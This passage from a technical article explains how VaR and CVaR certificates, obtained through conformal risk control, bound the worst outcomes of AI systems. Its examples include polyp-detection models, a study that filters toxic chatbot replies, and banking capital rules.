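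Calibrating the assembled system as a whole is often simpler, because its certificate then requires no calculation about the parts. Adding up the parts' failure rates also gives the wrong total for some designs. If the second copy of B is a backup, so that harm occurs only when both copies fail, and the copies fail independently, then harm occurs in only 0.16% of cases.

### What happens when someone optimises under a VaR limit

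A quantile limit also changes what people build, and the best-known analysis of this effect comes from finance. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) models an investor who decides in advance how much wealth to hold in each possible future state of the economy. Securing wealth for a deep recession is expensive because goods are scarce then. The investor maximises expected utility on a fixed budget, but must keep the probability of wealth falling below a certain floor to at most, say, 1%.

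The best plan under this limit treats three kinds of state differently:

1. In good states, wealth stays above the floor, as it would without the limit.
2. In moderately bad states, the investor buys enough insurance to end up exactly at the floor.
3. In the worst states, which have a total probability of exactly 1%, the investor buys no insurance.

The investor leaves the worst states uninsured because they are the most expensive to insure and the limit counts every breach of the floor equally. The investor's wealth and attitude to risk do not affect which states these are. Insuring the moderately bad states uses up part of the budget, so the investor has less wealth in the worst states than they would have had with no limit.

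For a standard family of utility functions and a simple model of prices, Basak and Shapiro prove that the expected size of large losses is at least as high with the VaR limit as without it. In the cases they computed, with a floor at 90% of initial wealth, losses in the worst states were only 1% to 10% larger with the limit.

They also report much larger ratios, often between 2 and 10, but these compare losses under the VaR limit with losses under a different rule, which caps the expected size of the shortfall below the floor. Under that rule, the investor buys partial insurance for the worst states. The ratio depends heavily on how strict the cap is. When the two rules allow roughly the same expected loss overall, an investor with logarithmic utility and a three-month horizon loses about 1.3 to 2 times as much in the worst states under the VaR limit as under the cap. The range of 2 to 10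 therefore doesn't measure the harm from the VaR limit alone.

The result also depends on how prices move. *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* adds sudden price jumps and finds that the investor moves towards full insurance, which eases the problem.

An AI developer can make a similar trade. Suppose a polyp model misses half the polyp in the hardest 10% of images and nothing in the rest. Its 95% VaR is 0.5, but the target is 0.1. After retraining, it misses a tenth of the polyp in half of the hard images and the whole polyp in the other half. The 95% VaR falls to 0.1, which meets the target, but the mean loss rises from 0.05 to 0.055 and the severe-failure rate rises from 0 to 5%.

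Conformal risk control can't cause this by itself, because a more cautious setting never raises the loss on any case. The danger comes earlier, when the developer trains a model or picks one from several candidates.

An experiment by Snell and colleagues gives limited evidence on how choosing a candidate by its VaR bound affects its CVaR bound. They chose the score threshold for a model that lists the objects in a photograph, using a loss that counts both missed objects and false ones. The threshold with the lowest VaR bound had a VaR bound of 0.179 and a CVaR bound of 0.460, while the threshold with the lowest CVaR bound had bounds of 0.190 and 0.453. Choosing by VaR therefore raised the CVaR bound by less than 2%, which is within the variation between trials. But adjusting a single threshold gives little room to improve results on some images by worsening them on others. The experiment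 does not test retraining a large model, which gives far more room for such trade-offs.

### Why banking regulators moved away from 99% VaR

When the 2008 financial crisis began, banks had to hold capital in proportion to a 99% VaR of their trading losses. The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) criticises this rule for failing to capture tail risk and says the VaR calculation also "incentivised banks to take on tail risk", much as Basak and Shapiro's model predicts.

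The Committee decided to replace 99% VaR with 97.5% expected shortfall. It chose the lower level because it expected the new measure to capture about as much risk as the old one, with more stable results. For a normal distribution, the two are almost identical, with 99% VaR at 2.33 standard deviations above the mean and 97.5% expected shortfall at 2.34. They differ much more when losses are rare and large. If a portfolio has a 0.5% chance of losing 1,000 and otherwise loses nothing, its 99% VaR is 0 and its 97.5% expected shortfall is 200.

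Besides the choice of measure, the Committee blamed the use of recent, calm market data, which left banks with too little capital going into the crisis. Expected shortfall calculated from the same data would have had the same weakness, so the new rules require banks to calibrate it to a period of severe stress.

Banks still use VaR, however. Under the Basel Committee's current rules, *Calculation of RWA for market risk*, they use a 99.9% VaR over one year for the risk that borrowers default. They also check their models by comparing daily profits and losses with VaR, which is easy because it only involves counting. If a 99% VaR is correct, losses should exceed it on two or three days in a trading year of 250 days.

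### Where a quantile bound works well

Counting is also the main advantage of VaR for AI systems. A developer who wants severe failures in at most one case in a million can set q just below s and certify VaR at the 99.9999% level. That takes at least 999,999 calibration cases with no severe failure. Reaching the same rate through the mean takes about 1.1 million cases with practically no loss of any kind, whereas the quantile certificate allows small mistakes.

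A quantile bound also needs no cap on losses. It depends only on whether each loss exceeds a threshold q, and this yes-or-no loss is never above 1, so conformal risk control adds 1 to the calibration total where the mean version adds B, the largest possible loss. If losses can reach 1,000, certifying a mean of 0.04 takes at least 24,999 cases, whereas certifying a 95% VaR takes at least 19. If losses have no upper limit, the mean version works only if the developer first maps them to a bounded range, for example with the inverse tangent. This mapping doesn't affect a quantile certificate, because a loss exceeds q exactly when its inverse tangent exceeds the inverse tangent of q.

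Quantile bounds can be tighter in practice too. In Snell and colleagues' photograph experiment, the best method for VaR gave an upper bound of 0.166, and the actual value was 0.132. The best method for CVaR gave an upper bound of 0.419, and the actual value was 0.207.

A developer can set limits at several levels to control more of the tail. The table lists three limits for a polyp model and the number of calibration images, out of 1,000, that may exceed each one under conformal risk control.

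| Level | Limit on the loss | Share of cases that may exceed it | Calibration images that may exceed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 | 10% | 99 |
| 99% | 0.3 | 1% | 9 |
| 99.9% | 0.8 | 0.1% | 0 |

To meet all three, the developer finds the smallest λ that satisfies each limit and deploys the most cautious of them. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this works for any collection of risks, since extra caution can't break a limit that a less cautious setting already meets. (Snell and colleagues' method instead bounds the whole quantile curve at once.)

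The 90% limit alone allows a mean loss of up to 0.19 and a severe-failure rate of up to 10%. All three limits together cap the mean loss at 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.09 × 0.3 + 0.009 × 0.8 + 0.001 × 1, or about 0.125, and the severe-failure rate at 0.1%.

Above the highest quantile level, losses can still be anything up to the cap. At ten million requests a day, the 0.1% above that level is 10,000 requests, and the model could miss the whole polyp in every one of them. Adding a bound at the 99.99% level would reduce that number to 1,000, but it would require at least 9,999 calibration images.

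## What does a CVaR bound say about the worst outcomes?

Unlike a quantile certificate, a CVaR certificate depends on how large the losses above the quantile limit are. System B fails totally in 4% of cases, which leaves its 95% VaR at 0 but raises its 95% CVaR to 0.8.

### CVaR as a minimum

Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that CVaR is the lowest value of a simple function of one number, t:

CVaR_β(L) = min over t of { t + E[(L−t)₊] / (1−β) }.

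The term (L−t)₊ is the amount by which the loss exceeds t, or 0 if it doesn't. One can think of t as a reserve that a hospital sets aside for every case, whether or not it needs the money. The hospital also pays a penalty of 1/(1−β) for each unit of loss beyond the reserve, which is 20 per unit at β = 0.95. CVaR is the lowest average cost the hospital can reach by choosing t.

The reserve with the lowest average cost is the VaR. Suppose the hospital raises its reserve t by a tiny amount ε. It pays ε more on every case and saves ε/(1−β) on each case whose loss exceeds t, so the average saving is ε × P(L > t)/(1−β). Raising the reserve therefore lowers the average cost as long as the loss exceeds t in more than a share 1−β of cases. The VaR is defined as the smallest t for which this is no longer true, so the average cost stops falling there. The slope of the average cost is (F(t) − β)/(1−β),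 which is negative below the VaR and never negative above it. If F equals β over a range of losses, every t in that range gives the same minimum, and the VaR is the lowest of them.

For system D, which has a loss of 1 in 1% of cases and 0.2 in another 15%, the function takes these values at β = 0.95:

| t | Average excess over t | t + 20 × average excess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.58 |
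| 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

The minimum is at t = 0.2, D's VaR, and its value of 0.36 is D's CVaR.

A badly chosen t can only overstate the CVaR. A developer can therefore fix t before looking at the calibration data and run conformal risk control on the transformed loss t + (L−t)₊/(1−β), because an upper bound on the mean of that loss is also an upper bound on the CVaR. The transformed loss has a larger maximum, which loosens the bound. With t = 0.2 and β = 0.95 it can reach 16.2, so the method adds 16.2 to the calibration total instead of 1. A poor choice of t loosens the bound much more. With t = 0.1, no amount of data would certify that D's CVaR is below 0.58.

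### When the quantile falls inside a lump

Many of D's cases share the same loss of 0.2. Lined up from lowest to highest loss, they run from the 84% position to the 99% position, so the 95% level cuts through the middle of them. The worst 5% of cases then consists of the 1% with loss 1 and enough of the 0.2 cases to fill the other 4%:

(0.01 × 1 + 0.04 × 0.2)/0.05 = 0.36.

*Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) proved that the minimum formula still holds when the distribution has lumps of probability at single loss values, and that the formula splits those lumps in this way. The paper also wrote CVaR as a weighted average of the VaR and the mean of all losses strictly above it. The weight on the VaR is (F(VaR) − β)/(1 − β), here (0.99 − 0.95)/0.05 = 0.8, so CVaR is again 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36.

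Averaging every loss at or above the VaR, which gave the wrong answer for the ten polyp images, would give 0.25 for D. Averaging only the losses strictly above the VaR would give 1. Unlike CVaR, neither average is a coherent measure of risk when the distribution has lumps. *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) gives an example with four equally likely outcomes and a level of 7/8. The worst 1/8 of the probability is half of the worst outcome's probability, so CVaR equals the largest loss. A 95% CVaR computed from ten test images also equals the largest loss, because the worst 5% is half of one image's share.

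Splitting lumps also makes CVaR change smoothly with the level. D's VaR stays at 0.2 from the 95% level to the 99% level, then jumps to 1 just above 99%, while its CVaR rises steadily from 0.36 at 95% to 1 at 99%. A vendor can still make a system look better by choosing a low level, which averages the failures with more good cases, but the failures still count toward the CVaR.

The calculation for all four systems is short:

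| System | Losses in the worst 5% of cases | 95% VaR | 95% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 throughout | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| B | 1 in 4% of all cases, 0 in 1% | 0 | 0.04/0.05 = 0.80 |
| C | 0.5 throughout | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| D | 1 in 1% of all cases, 0.2 in 4% | 0.2 | 0.018/0.05 = 0.36 |

System B has the lowest VaR of the four and the highest CVaR. CVaR also reflects improvements to B that VaR misses. Cutting B's failure rate from 4% to 0.1% lowers its CVaR from 0.8 to 0.02 but leaves its VaR at 0. Above a failure rate of 5%, however, every outcome in the worst 5% is a total failure, so CVaR is 1 whether the rate is 5.1% or 50%.

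### What a bound of c rules out

Suppose a developer certifies that the CVaR at level β is at most c. The VaR and the mean can't exceed the CVaR, so they are at most c too, and no more than a share 1−β of cases have a loss above c. (The bound also limits the average loss of any group that makes up at least a share 1−β of cases.)

The limit on severe failures takes a little more work. It applies when the severity threshold s is above c.

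1. If severe failures made up a share 1−β of cases or more, every case in the worst share would have a loss of at least s. The CVaR would then be at least s, which is more than c. So severe failures make up less than 1−β, and all of them lie in the worst share.
2. The losses in the worst share average at most c, so they contribute at most (1−β)c to the overall mean.
3. As in Markov's bound, severe failures alone contribute at least ps. So ps is at most (1−β)c, and

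p ≤ (1−β)c/s.

With β = 0.95, c = 0.36 and s = 0.9, at most 0.05 × 0.36/0.9 = 2% of cases can have a loss of 0.9 or more. No tighter limit follows from the CVaR alone, because a system with a loss of 0.9 in 2% of cases and 0 in the rest has a CVaR of exactly 0.36. If s is at or below c, the CVaR bound gives no limit, since every case could have a loss of c.

To get the same 2% from a certificate for the mean, a developer would need α = 0.018. System D could not obtain that certificate, because its mean loss is 0.04, mostly from mild errors. The CVaR certificate is less strict about small losses. A system with a loss of 0.36 in every case would pass it, even though its mean would be 20 times 0.018.

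D's true severe-failure rate is 1%, half the limit. The limit is higher because it is calculated as if every other case in the worst share had zero loss, whereas in D those cases have a loss of 0.2. If a developer knows that the VaR is at least v, then no loss in the worst share is below v, and the same argument gives p ≤ (1−β)(c−v)/(s−v). For D, with v = 0.2, this limit is 1.1%. But it requires a lower limit on the VaR, and an ordinary quantile certificate provides only an upper limit.

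### What the average leaves open

CVaR is the mean loss within the worst share of outcomes, so it has the weaknesses of a mean there. The systems below all have a 95% CVaR of 0.36. The last column assumes ten million requests a day.

| Losses in the worst 5% of cases | Severe-failure rate (s = 0.9) | Severe failures per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 throughout | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 1% of all cases, 0.2 in 4% (system D) | 1% | 100,000 |
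| 1 in 1.8% of all cases, 0 in 3.2% | 1.8% | 180,000 |
| 0.9 in 2% of all cases, 0 in 3% | 2% | 200,000 |

Very rare failures barely affect CVaR unless their losses can be much larger than 1. A total failure, with a loss of 1, in one case in a million adds at most 0.00002 to the 95% CVaR, even though it happens ten times a day at ten million cases a day. If the loss were 18,000, that one case in a million would bring the CVaR to 0.36 by itself.

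Retraining a model can lower its VaR while making its worst losses more severe, and a CVaR limit closes this loophole. The polyp model described earlier lowered its VaR from 0.5 to 0.1 by missing the whole polyp in half of the hard images, which raised its 95% CVaR from 0.5 to 1. But a developer can still offset more total failures by reducing milder losses within the worst share of cases. If the developer of system D halves the mild losses from 0.2 to 0.1, total failures can rise from 1% to about 1.4% of cases before the CVaR returns to 0.36. The system would then be worse for a buyer who cares mainly about total failures, even though it meets the same CVaR bound.

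Training a model to minimise CVaR also changes what it predicts. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* that losses below t no longer matter once t is fixed, because the minimum formula counts only the excess over t. In their example, an event has two possible outcomes with true probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. With t = 0.5, the best prediction is about 0.61 and 0.39, which is less accurate than the true probabilities but reduces the loss on the less likely outcome from 1.61 to 0.93. The loss on the likelier outcome rises to exactly 0.5, which is not counted because it does not exceed t.

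### An experiment with toxic replies

The 2025 chatbot study by Chen and colleagues is a test of CVaR certificates on a language model. Their method doesn't retrain the model. It filters candidate replies with an automatic toxicity scorer, and the loss is the worst human rating among those that score below the cutoff. The developer chooses the cutoff as follows:

1. For each calibration prompt, the model generates 40 replies. The system discards clumsy ones and near-duplicates and keeps at most 32 candidates.
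2. For every possible cutoff, the developer computes an upper confidence bound on the CVaR of the losses.
3. The developer starts from the strictest cutoff, loosens it for as long as the bound stays at or below the target, and deploys the last cutoff that passes.

The loss is the worst rating among the surviving candidates, so the system can show the user any of them without breaking the guarantee.

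Chen and colleagues drew 10,000 prompts at random from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset for testing whether language models produce toxic text. The replies came from LLaMA 2 7B, a small open-weight model that Meta released in 2023. Human ratings for hundreds of thousands of replies would have been expensive, so they used scores from a toxicity classifier called Detoxify instead. They then built three automatic scorers by retraining Detoxify on only the most and least toxic comments in a public dataset, which made the scorers' ratings differ from the original's. The scorers' rank correlations with the "human" scores from the original Detoxify were 0.57, 0.68 and 0.78.

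In each run, they used 60% of the prompts for calibration and 40% for testing. They set β to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, with targets from 0.15 to 0.35 and 95% confidence. These targets were demanding. Removing the most toxic 1% of responses still left the CVaR at about 0.81. Removing about 10% lowered it to 0.36, and removing 20% lowered it to 0.14.

The experiment compared three ways to compute the upper bound:

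- The L-statistic bound is Chen and colleagues' own. (An L-statistic is a weighted sum of the sorted losses.) It takes the CVaR of the calibration losses and adds 1.645 standard errors. To get the standard error, the developer raises every loss below the sample VaR up to the VaR, takes the standard deviation, and divides by (1−β)√n.
- The DKW bound, named after Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz, puts a band of constant width around the cumulative distribution function.
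- The Berk–Jones bound also uses a band around the whole function, but makes it narrower near the extremes, where CVaR needs precision.

All three methods kept the CVaR on the test prompts below the target. The L-statistic bound came closest to the target, and its advantage grew with β. This is because the DKW band, with 6,000 calibration prompts, is about 1.75 percentage points wide on each side, so the DKW bound is calculated as if the worst 1.75% of prompts had the maximum loss. At β = 0.9, this alone adds 0.175 to the bound, more than the strictest target.

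A tighter bound allows a looser cutoff, so the chatbot takes less compute to run. Chen and colleagues measured the average number of replies the model had to generate until one scored below the cutoff. If a quarter of the replies to a prompt pass, that prompt takes four attempts on average. The L-statistic bound required the fewest replies, and the number also fell as the scorer agreed better with the "human" ratings.

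The guarantee doesn't cover a chatbot that keeps generating replies until one passes. In calibration, the chatbot declines to answer a prompt if no candidate passes, and the loss is 0. A chatbot that keeps generating will eventually answer some of those prompts, and the calibration never measured the toxicity of those answers. To stay within the guarantee, the chatbot has to stop after the same number of candidates as in calibration and decline if none has passed.

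### What the toxicity certificate means for a user

Someone who reads "the CVaR of toxicity is at most 0.25" may want to know how often the chatbot will produce something extremely toxic. The bound (1−β)c/s answers this for a toxicity of 0.9 or more:

| Level β | Target 0.15 | Target 0.25 | Target 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3% | 13.9% | 19.4% |
| 0.75 | 4.2% | 6.9% | 9.7% |
| 0.9 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 3.9% |

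Even the strictest combination allows one very toxic reply in 60 prompts. The true rates were probably lower, since the worst share also contains milder replies, but the certificate doesn't guarantee a lower rate. It also doesn't restrict which prompts get the toxic replies, beyond the limit for large groups. The numbers in this experiment are based on Detoxify's scores, so a reply that people would find vile has a low loss if Detoxify gives it a low score.

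The finite-sample guarantees claimed in the study's introduction hold for the DKW and Berk–Jones bounds, but not for the L-statistic bound. The theorem for that bound guarantees 95% confidence only in the limit of large samples, so it doesn't establish the confidence level for 6,000 prompts or any other finite number. At β = 0.9, the worst 10% of 6,000 prompts contains 600, so the approximation is probably good. It is probably less reliable at β = 0.999, because only six prompts would fall in the worst 0.1%.

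The approximation breaks down when failures are rare. Suppose a system fails totally in 0.2% of cases and is otherwise harmless, so that its 99% CVaR is 0.2. In 13.5% of samples of 1,000 cases, there are no failures, so the calibration losses and their standard deviation are all 0, and the L-statistic bound on CVaR is 0. The bound is therefore wrong in at least 13.5% of samples, when it should be wrong in at most 5%. The theorem excludes this system because it assumes that losses are not concentrated at single values, but giving the harmless outputs tiny, varied losses would satisfy the assumption and barely change the result.

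### Can anyone check a forecast of CVaR?

A long-running objection to CVaR in finance is that forecasts of it are hard to compare. A measure is called elicitable if some scoring rule gives the best expected score only to the true value. The mean is elicitable, because forecasting the mean minimizes the expected squared error, and VaR is elicitable too. Gneiting (2009) pointed out in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that CVaR is not elicitable, so no scoring rule can rank forecasts of CVaR alone.

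CVaR is not elicitable because it violates a condition on mixtures that *Coherence and elicitability* (2013) sets out. If two loss distributions have the same value of an elicitable measure, a mixture of them must have that value too. The same forecast gets the best expected score under both distributions, and if a coin toss decides which one the loss comes from, the expected score is the average of the two, so that forecast is still the best. For example, System C has a 95% CVaR of 0.5, and so does a system that fails totally in 2.5% of cases and is otherwise harmless. A half-and-half mixture of the two has a loss of 1 in 1.25% of cases and 0.5 in 4%, so its CVaR is (0.0125 × 1 + 0.0375 × 0.5)/0.05 = 0.625.

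If a company certifies two chatbots at a CVaR of 0.5 each and sends each request to one of them at random, the combined service can have a CVaR of 0.625. By contrast, a bound on the mean or on VaR that holds for both chatbots also holds for the combined service.

The objection that CVaR isn't elicitable matters less for certificates than for forecasts. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015) explain in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* that ranking rival forecasts requires elicitability, but checking whether a stated risk is correct doesn't. A CVaR certificate only has to be checked, and a buyer can do that by collecting new losses from the deployed system and testing whether its CVaR is within the limit. Elicitability becomes important when the risk changes daily, each forecaster issues a new figure every day, and there is only one loss per day to judge them by.

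Even then there is a remedy. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that VaR and CVaR are elicitable as a pair under mild conditions. The minimum formula explains why this is possible, because VaR is the t at which the function is lowest and CVaR is the value it has there. Suppose a forecaster states a VaR of v and a positive CVaR of e, and then a loss L occurs. One score that works, with lower being better, is

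ln e + [v + (L−v)₊/(1−β)]/e.

For any e, the average of the square bracket is lowest when v is the true VaR, and that minimum is the true CVaR. This leaves ln e + CVaR/e, which is lowest when e is the true CVaR.

For system D, the correct pair, a VaR of 0.2 and a CVaR of 0.36, has an expected score of −0.02. A forecaster who gets the VaR right but puts the CVaR at 0.5 scores 0.03. One who gets the CVaR right but puts the VaR at 0 scores 1.20, which is far worse. Because the remedy compares pairs of estimates, a buyer who cares only about CVaR can't use it to find the best CVaR forecast. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) also notes this limit. Many scores satisfy the condition, and Fissler and colleagues leave open which one a regulator should use.

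Recent work on calibrating such forecasts has the same difficulty. *Finite-Sample Conformal Risk Bounds for Joint Value-at-Risk and Expected-Shortfall Forecasting* (Ye, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to daily forecasts for exchange rates and Bitcoin. The loss used for calibration reflects how often the actual loss exceeds the forecast VaR and by how much, relative to the gap between the forecast VaR and CVaR. The guarantee covers this substitute loss, so it supports the CVaR forecast only if the forecast gap is accurate. On a joint score for the VaR and CVaR forecasts, the method reached 0.431, against 0.439 and 0.441 for the strongest conformal alternatives, a difference that was not statistically significant.

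## Why does a CVaR bound cover every subpopulation above a given size?

A 95% CVaR certificate limits the average loss over the worst 5% of cases. No other 5% of cases can have a higher average, because the worst ones are already in that group. The certificate therefore limits the average loss of every group that makes up at least 5% of cases, including groups the developer never thought to check.

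### CVaR as the worst reweighting

To make this exact, imagine a critic who wants the system to look as bad as possible and may choose how much each case counts. Let r be the factor by which the critic multiplies a case's ordinary weight. The factors must average 1, so that the total weight stays the same, and none may exceed 1/(1−β). The highest average loss the critic can reach is the CVaR:

CVaR_β(L) = max over r of E[rL], where 0 ≤ r ≤ 1/(1−β) and E[r] = 1.

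Mathematicians call this the dual formula, because it gives as a maximum what Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula gives as a minimum.

Suppose ten equally likely polyp images have losses 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 1. Their mean loss is 0.22. At β = 0.8 the critic may multiply a weight by at most 5, so an image's share of the weight can rise from 10% to 50%. Putting half the weight on each of the two worst images gives (0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.80, the average over the worst 20%.

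At β = 0.75 the largest factor is 4, so no image can have more than 40% of the weight. The critic can start from equal weights and move them towards the worst images:

| Weight moved | From images with losses | To the image with loss | Average loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 0.22 |
| 30% | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.52 |
| 30% | 0, 0, 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.70 |

Moving more weight can't raise the average loss, because the two worst images are at their cap and the remaining 20% of the weight is on the next worst, which has loss 0.3. That 20% is half the cap, so this image counts half as much as each of the other two in the average over the worst 25%: (1 + 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3)/2.5 = 0.70.

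The same reasoning proves the formula for any list of cases. If one case has weight while a worse case is below its cap, moving weight to the worse case raises the average. The average is therefore highest when the worst cases are all at their caps. Each cap is 1/(1−β) times the case's share of the population, so the weight runs out once the worst cases make up a share 1−β of the population. If that share ends partway through a case, that case gets the remaining weight.

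A short calculation covers distributions of every shape. Let t be the VaR. Because the factors average 1,

E[rL] = t + E[r(L−t)] ≤ t + E[r(L−t)₊] ≤ t + E[(L−t)₊]/(1−β).

The last expression is the CVaR, by the minimum formula. The critic attains this value by giving every loss above t the largest allowed factor and putting the remaining weight on losses equal to t.

### From weights to groups

If a group makes up a share m of the population, reweighting its members by a factor of 1/m and everyone else by 0 gives the group's average loss. When m is at least 1−β, the factor 1/m is within the cap of 1/(1−β), so this average is at most the CVaR. A certificate that the CVaR is at most c therefore guarantees that every group with a share of at least 1−β has an average loss of at most c.

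In the ten-image example at β = 0.75, the CVaR bound covers all 968 groups of three or more images. The worst group has losses of 0.3, 0.6 and 1, which average 0.63, below the CVaR of 0.70.

A CVaR bound applies even to groups that nobody named in advance. Suppose a doctor notices a year later that the model seems to do badly on flat polyps in patients over 70. If such polyps make up at least 5% of cases, a 95% CVaR certificate already bounds their average loss. The certificate covers all groups of at least that size at once, so its error probability δ doesn't grow with the number of groups someone examines.

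The bound covers a group even if the hospital's records don't show who belongs to it. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe the population as a mixture of a hidden minority and everyone else, and equate CVaR with the expected loss of the worst minority of a given size. The minority could be patients who took a certain drug years ago, even if no file mentions it.

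Groups smaller than 1−β get a weaker limit. Suppose a group of mass m is too small, and add other cases until the enlarged group has mass 1−β. The enlarged group averages at most c, so it contributes at most (1−β)c to the overall mean. The added cases have losses of at least 0, so the original group contributes no more than that either. Its average loss is therefore at most

(1−β)c/m,

or the cap B if that is lower. For a 95% CVaR bound of 0.36, which system D meets exactly, the limits are:

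| Group's share of cases | Limit on its average loss |
|---|---|
| 5% or more | 0.36 |
| 4% | 0.45 |
| 3% | 0.60 |
| 2% | 0.90 |
| 1.8% or less | 1 (no limit) |

CVaR alone gives no tighter limit for a small group, because a system could have a loss of (1−β)c/m throughout the group and 0 elsewhere. The limit on the severe-failure rate, (1−β)c/s, is the special case where the group consists of the severe failures.

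For large groups, a mean certificate can give a tighter bound than a CVaR certificate. A mean certificate of 0.04 limits the average loss in a group making up 20% of the population to 0.04/0.2 = 0.2, well below the 0.36 allowed by the CVaR certificate.

A developer who knows which small group needs protection can certify the CVaR within that group. Snell and colleagues, for example, split a public dataset of nursery school applications by the family's financial status and bounded the CVaR of each half separately. The same method gave the best result for both halves. If a group makes up 10% of the population and has its own 95% CVaR certificate, the certificate covers every part of the group that makes up at least 0.5% of the population. This requires a separate set of calibration data for each group.

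### Protection against a change in the mix of cases

The factors r can also describe a change in how often each kind of case occurs. If flat polyps make up 2% of the developer's calibration cases and 10% of a hospital's cases, their factor is 5. If no kind of case becomes more than 1/(1−β) times as common, the dual formula limits the mean loss in the new population to c.

Suppose system B misses every flat polyp and nothing else, and flat polyps are 4% of cases at the original hospital. At a specialist clinic where they are 40% of cases, the mean loss is 0.40, ten times the certified mean. The 90% CVaR covers this shift because it allows for any type of case becoming up to 10 times as common. B's 90% CVaR is 0.04/0.1 = 0.40.

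Duchi and Namkoong point out that protecting groups and protecting against a changed mix are the same requirement. Any group of mass at least 1−β has factors within the cap. Conversely, we can obtain any permitted new mix by selecting each case from the old population with probability (1−β)r, which is never more than 1. The selected cases form a group of mass 1−β.

This guarantee limits only the mean loss after the change. A clinic that wants a 95% CVaR bound to hold after a fivefold increase in any kind of case needs a 99% CVaR bound beforehand, because 5% of the new population may have made up only 1% of the old one.

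Some changes are too large for a CVaR certificate at any practical level to cover. If one request in 100,000 uses a certain trick to make a chatbot produce toxic text, and the trick then spreads to one request in 100, its frequency rises by a factor of 1,000. Covering that increase takes a certificate at the 99.9% level. If an input never occurs in the calibration population but appears later, the factor is infinite.

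The formula also assumes that the loss on each case stays the same. Mansouri (2026), in *Fisher-Glass Learning*, tested image classifiers that did well on waterbirds photographed against water. Their accuracy was 93.2% when the birds were pasted onto other water backgrounds, but 40.6% when they were pasted onto land backgrounds. A low average loss on the original photographs would not have limited the errors on the altered ones.

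### Groups defined by outcomes and groups defined by attributes

The worst 5% of cases may have nothing in common except high losses. CVaR still treats them as a group because the critic can choose the weights after seeing the losses.

Many people who worry about groups mean only those defined by shared attributes, such as patients of a certain age or users who write in a certain language. To cover these groups, the developer can choose a set of attributes Z, replace each case's loss with the average loss of all cases that share its attributes, E[L|Z], and take the CVaR of those averages. If Z is age, the critic can then raise or lower the weight of 80-year-olds as a whole but can't pick out the 80-year-olds on whom the system failed.

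This version is never larger than the CVaR of the loss itself. For any t, the function (x−t)₊ is convex, so Jensen's inequality gives

(E[L|Z] − t)₊ ≤ E[(L−t)₊ | Z].

Averaging the losses first lets those below t cancel part of the excess above it. Averaging both sides over Z, dividing by 1−β and adding t gives the function in the minimum formula, for E[L|Z] on one side and for L on the other. The function for E[L|Z] is no higher at any t, so its minimum is no higher either.

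The gap between the two can be huge. The CVaR of system B's loss is 0.80 at the 95% level however its failures are spread, but the attribute version depends on whether Z helps to predict them:

| Where B fails | Attribute Z | Average loss given Z | 95% CVaR of that average |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a random 4% of images | Polyp shape | 0.04 for every shape | 0.04 |
| On flat polyps, 4% of images | Polyp shape | 1 for flat, 0 for others | 0.80 |
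| On flat polyps, all seen at one of two equally busy hospitals | Hospital | 0.08 at one, 0 at the other | 0.08 |

In the first row, the attribute version is no more informative about severe failures than the mean. A buyer who is worried about rare disasters of any kind should ask for the CVaR of the loss itself, because a low attribute-based figure may mean only that nobody can predict the disasters from Z.

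When the loss is always 0 or 1, CVaR gives no information beyond the mean. It equals the error rate divided by 1−β, or 1 if the error rate is above 1−β, so two classifiers with the same error rate have the same CVaR. The developer has to use attributes of the data to find out whether the errors fall on an identifiable group.

Defining groups by outcome can also pick out the wrong people. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) gives an example in which 15% of cases have an input x between −1 and 0 and the rest have x between 0 and 1. The correct output is |x|, but the majority's outputs also contain random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The model must be a straight line through the origin, and the loss is the absolute error. A line that fits the majority has an average loss of 1 on the minority and 0.80 on the majority.

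For that line, the worst 15% of cases have an average loss of about 1.89. About three quarters of them are majority cases, which are included because of noise that no model could predict. If x defines the groups instead, the worst 15% have an average loss of about 1.16, much closer to the minority's actual loss, and most of them are minority cases. Duchi and colleagues compare the outcome-based approach to gerrymandering because it guards against groups whose losses are high only by chance.

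### CVaR as a measure of fairness

Williamson and Menon (2019), in *Fairness risk measures*, apply CVaR to fairness between groups. They compute the average loss for each group defined by a sensitive feature, such as race or gender, and call a model perfectly fair if these averages are all equal. Real models rarely achieve that, so Williamson and Menon propose training a model to minimise the CVaR of the group averages. This works for features with many values or a continuous range, where comparing every pair of groups is impractical. If the loss is convex in the model's parameters, the CVaR is too, which makes it easier to minimise.

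*PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) applies the same dual formula to groups instead of single cases. The critic can raise a whole group's weight up to the cap but can't change the relative weights of the cases inside it.

With only a few groups, the developer may learn nothing from this measure beyond the worst group's average. Mansouri notes that for four groups of equal weight, the 95% level selects the worst group, since the worst 5% fits inside it. CVaR becomes more useful when a feature defines many small groups. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) proposes it as a replacement for the largest gap between any group and the rest. CVaR is more lenient because it accounts for the weight of the badly treated groups.

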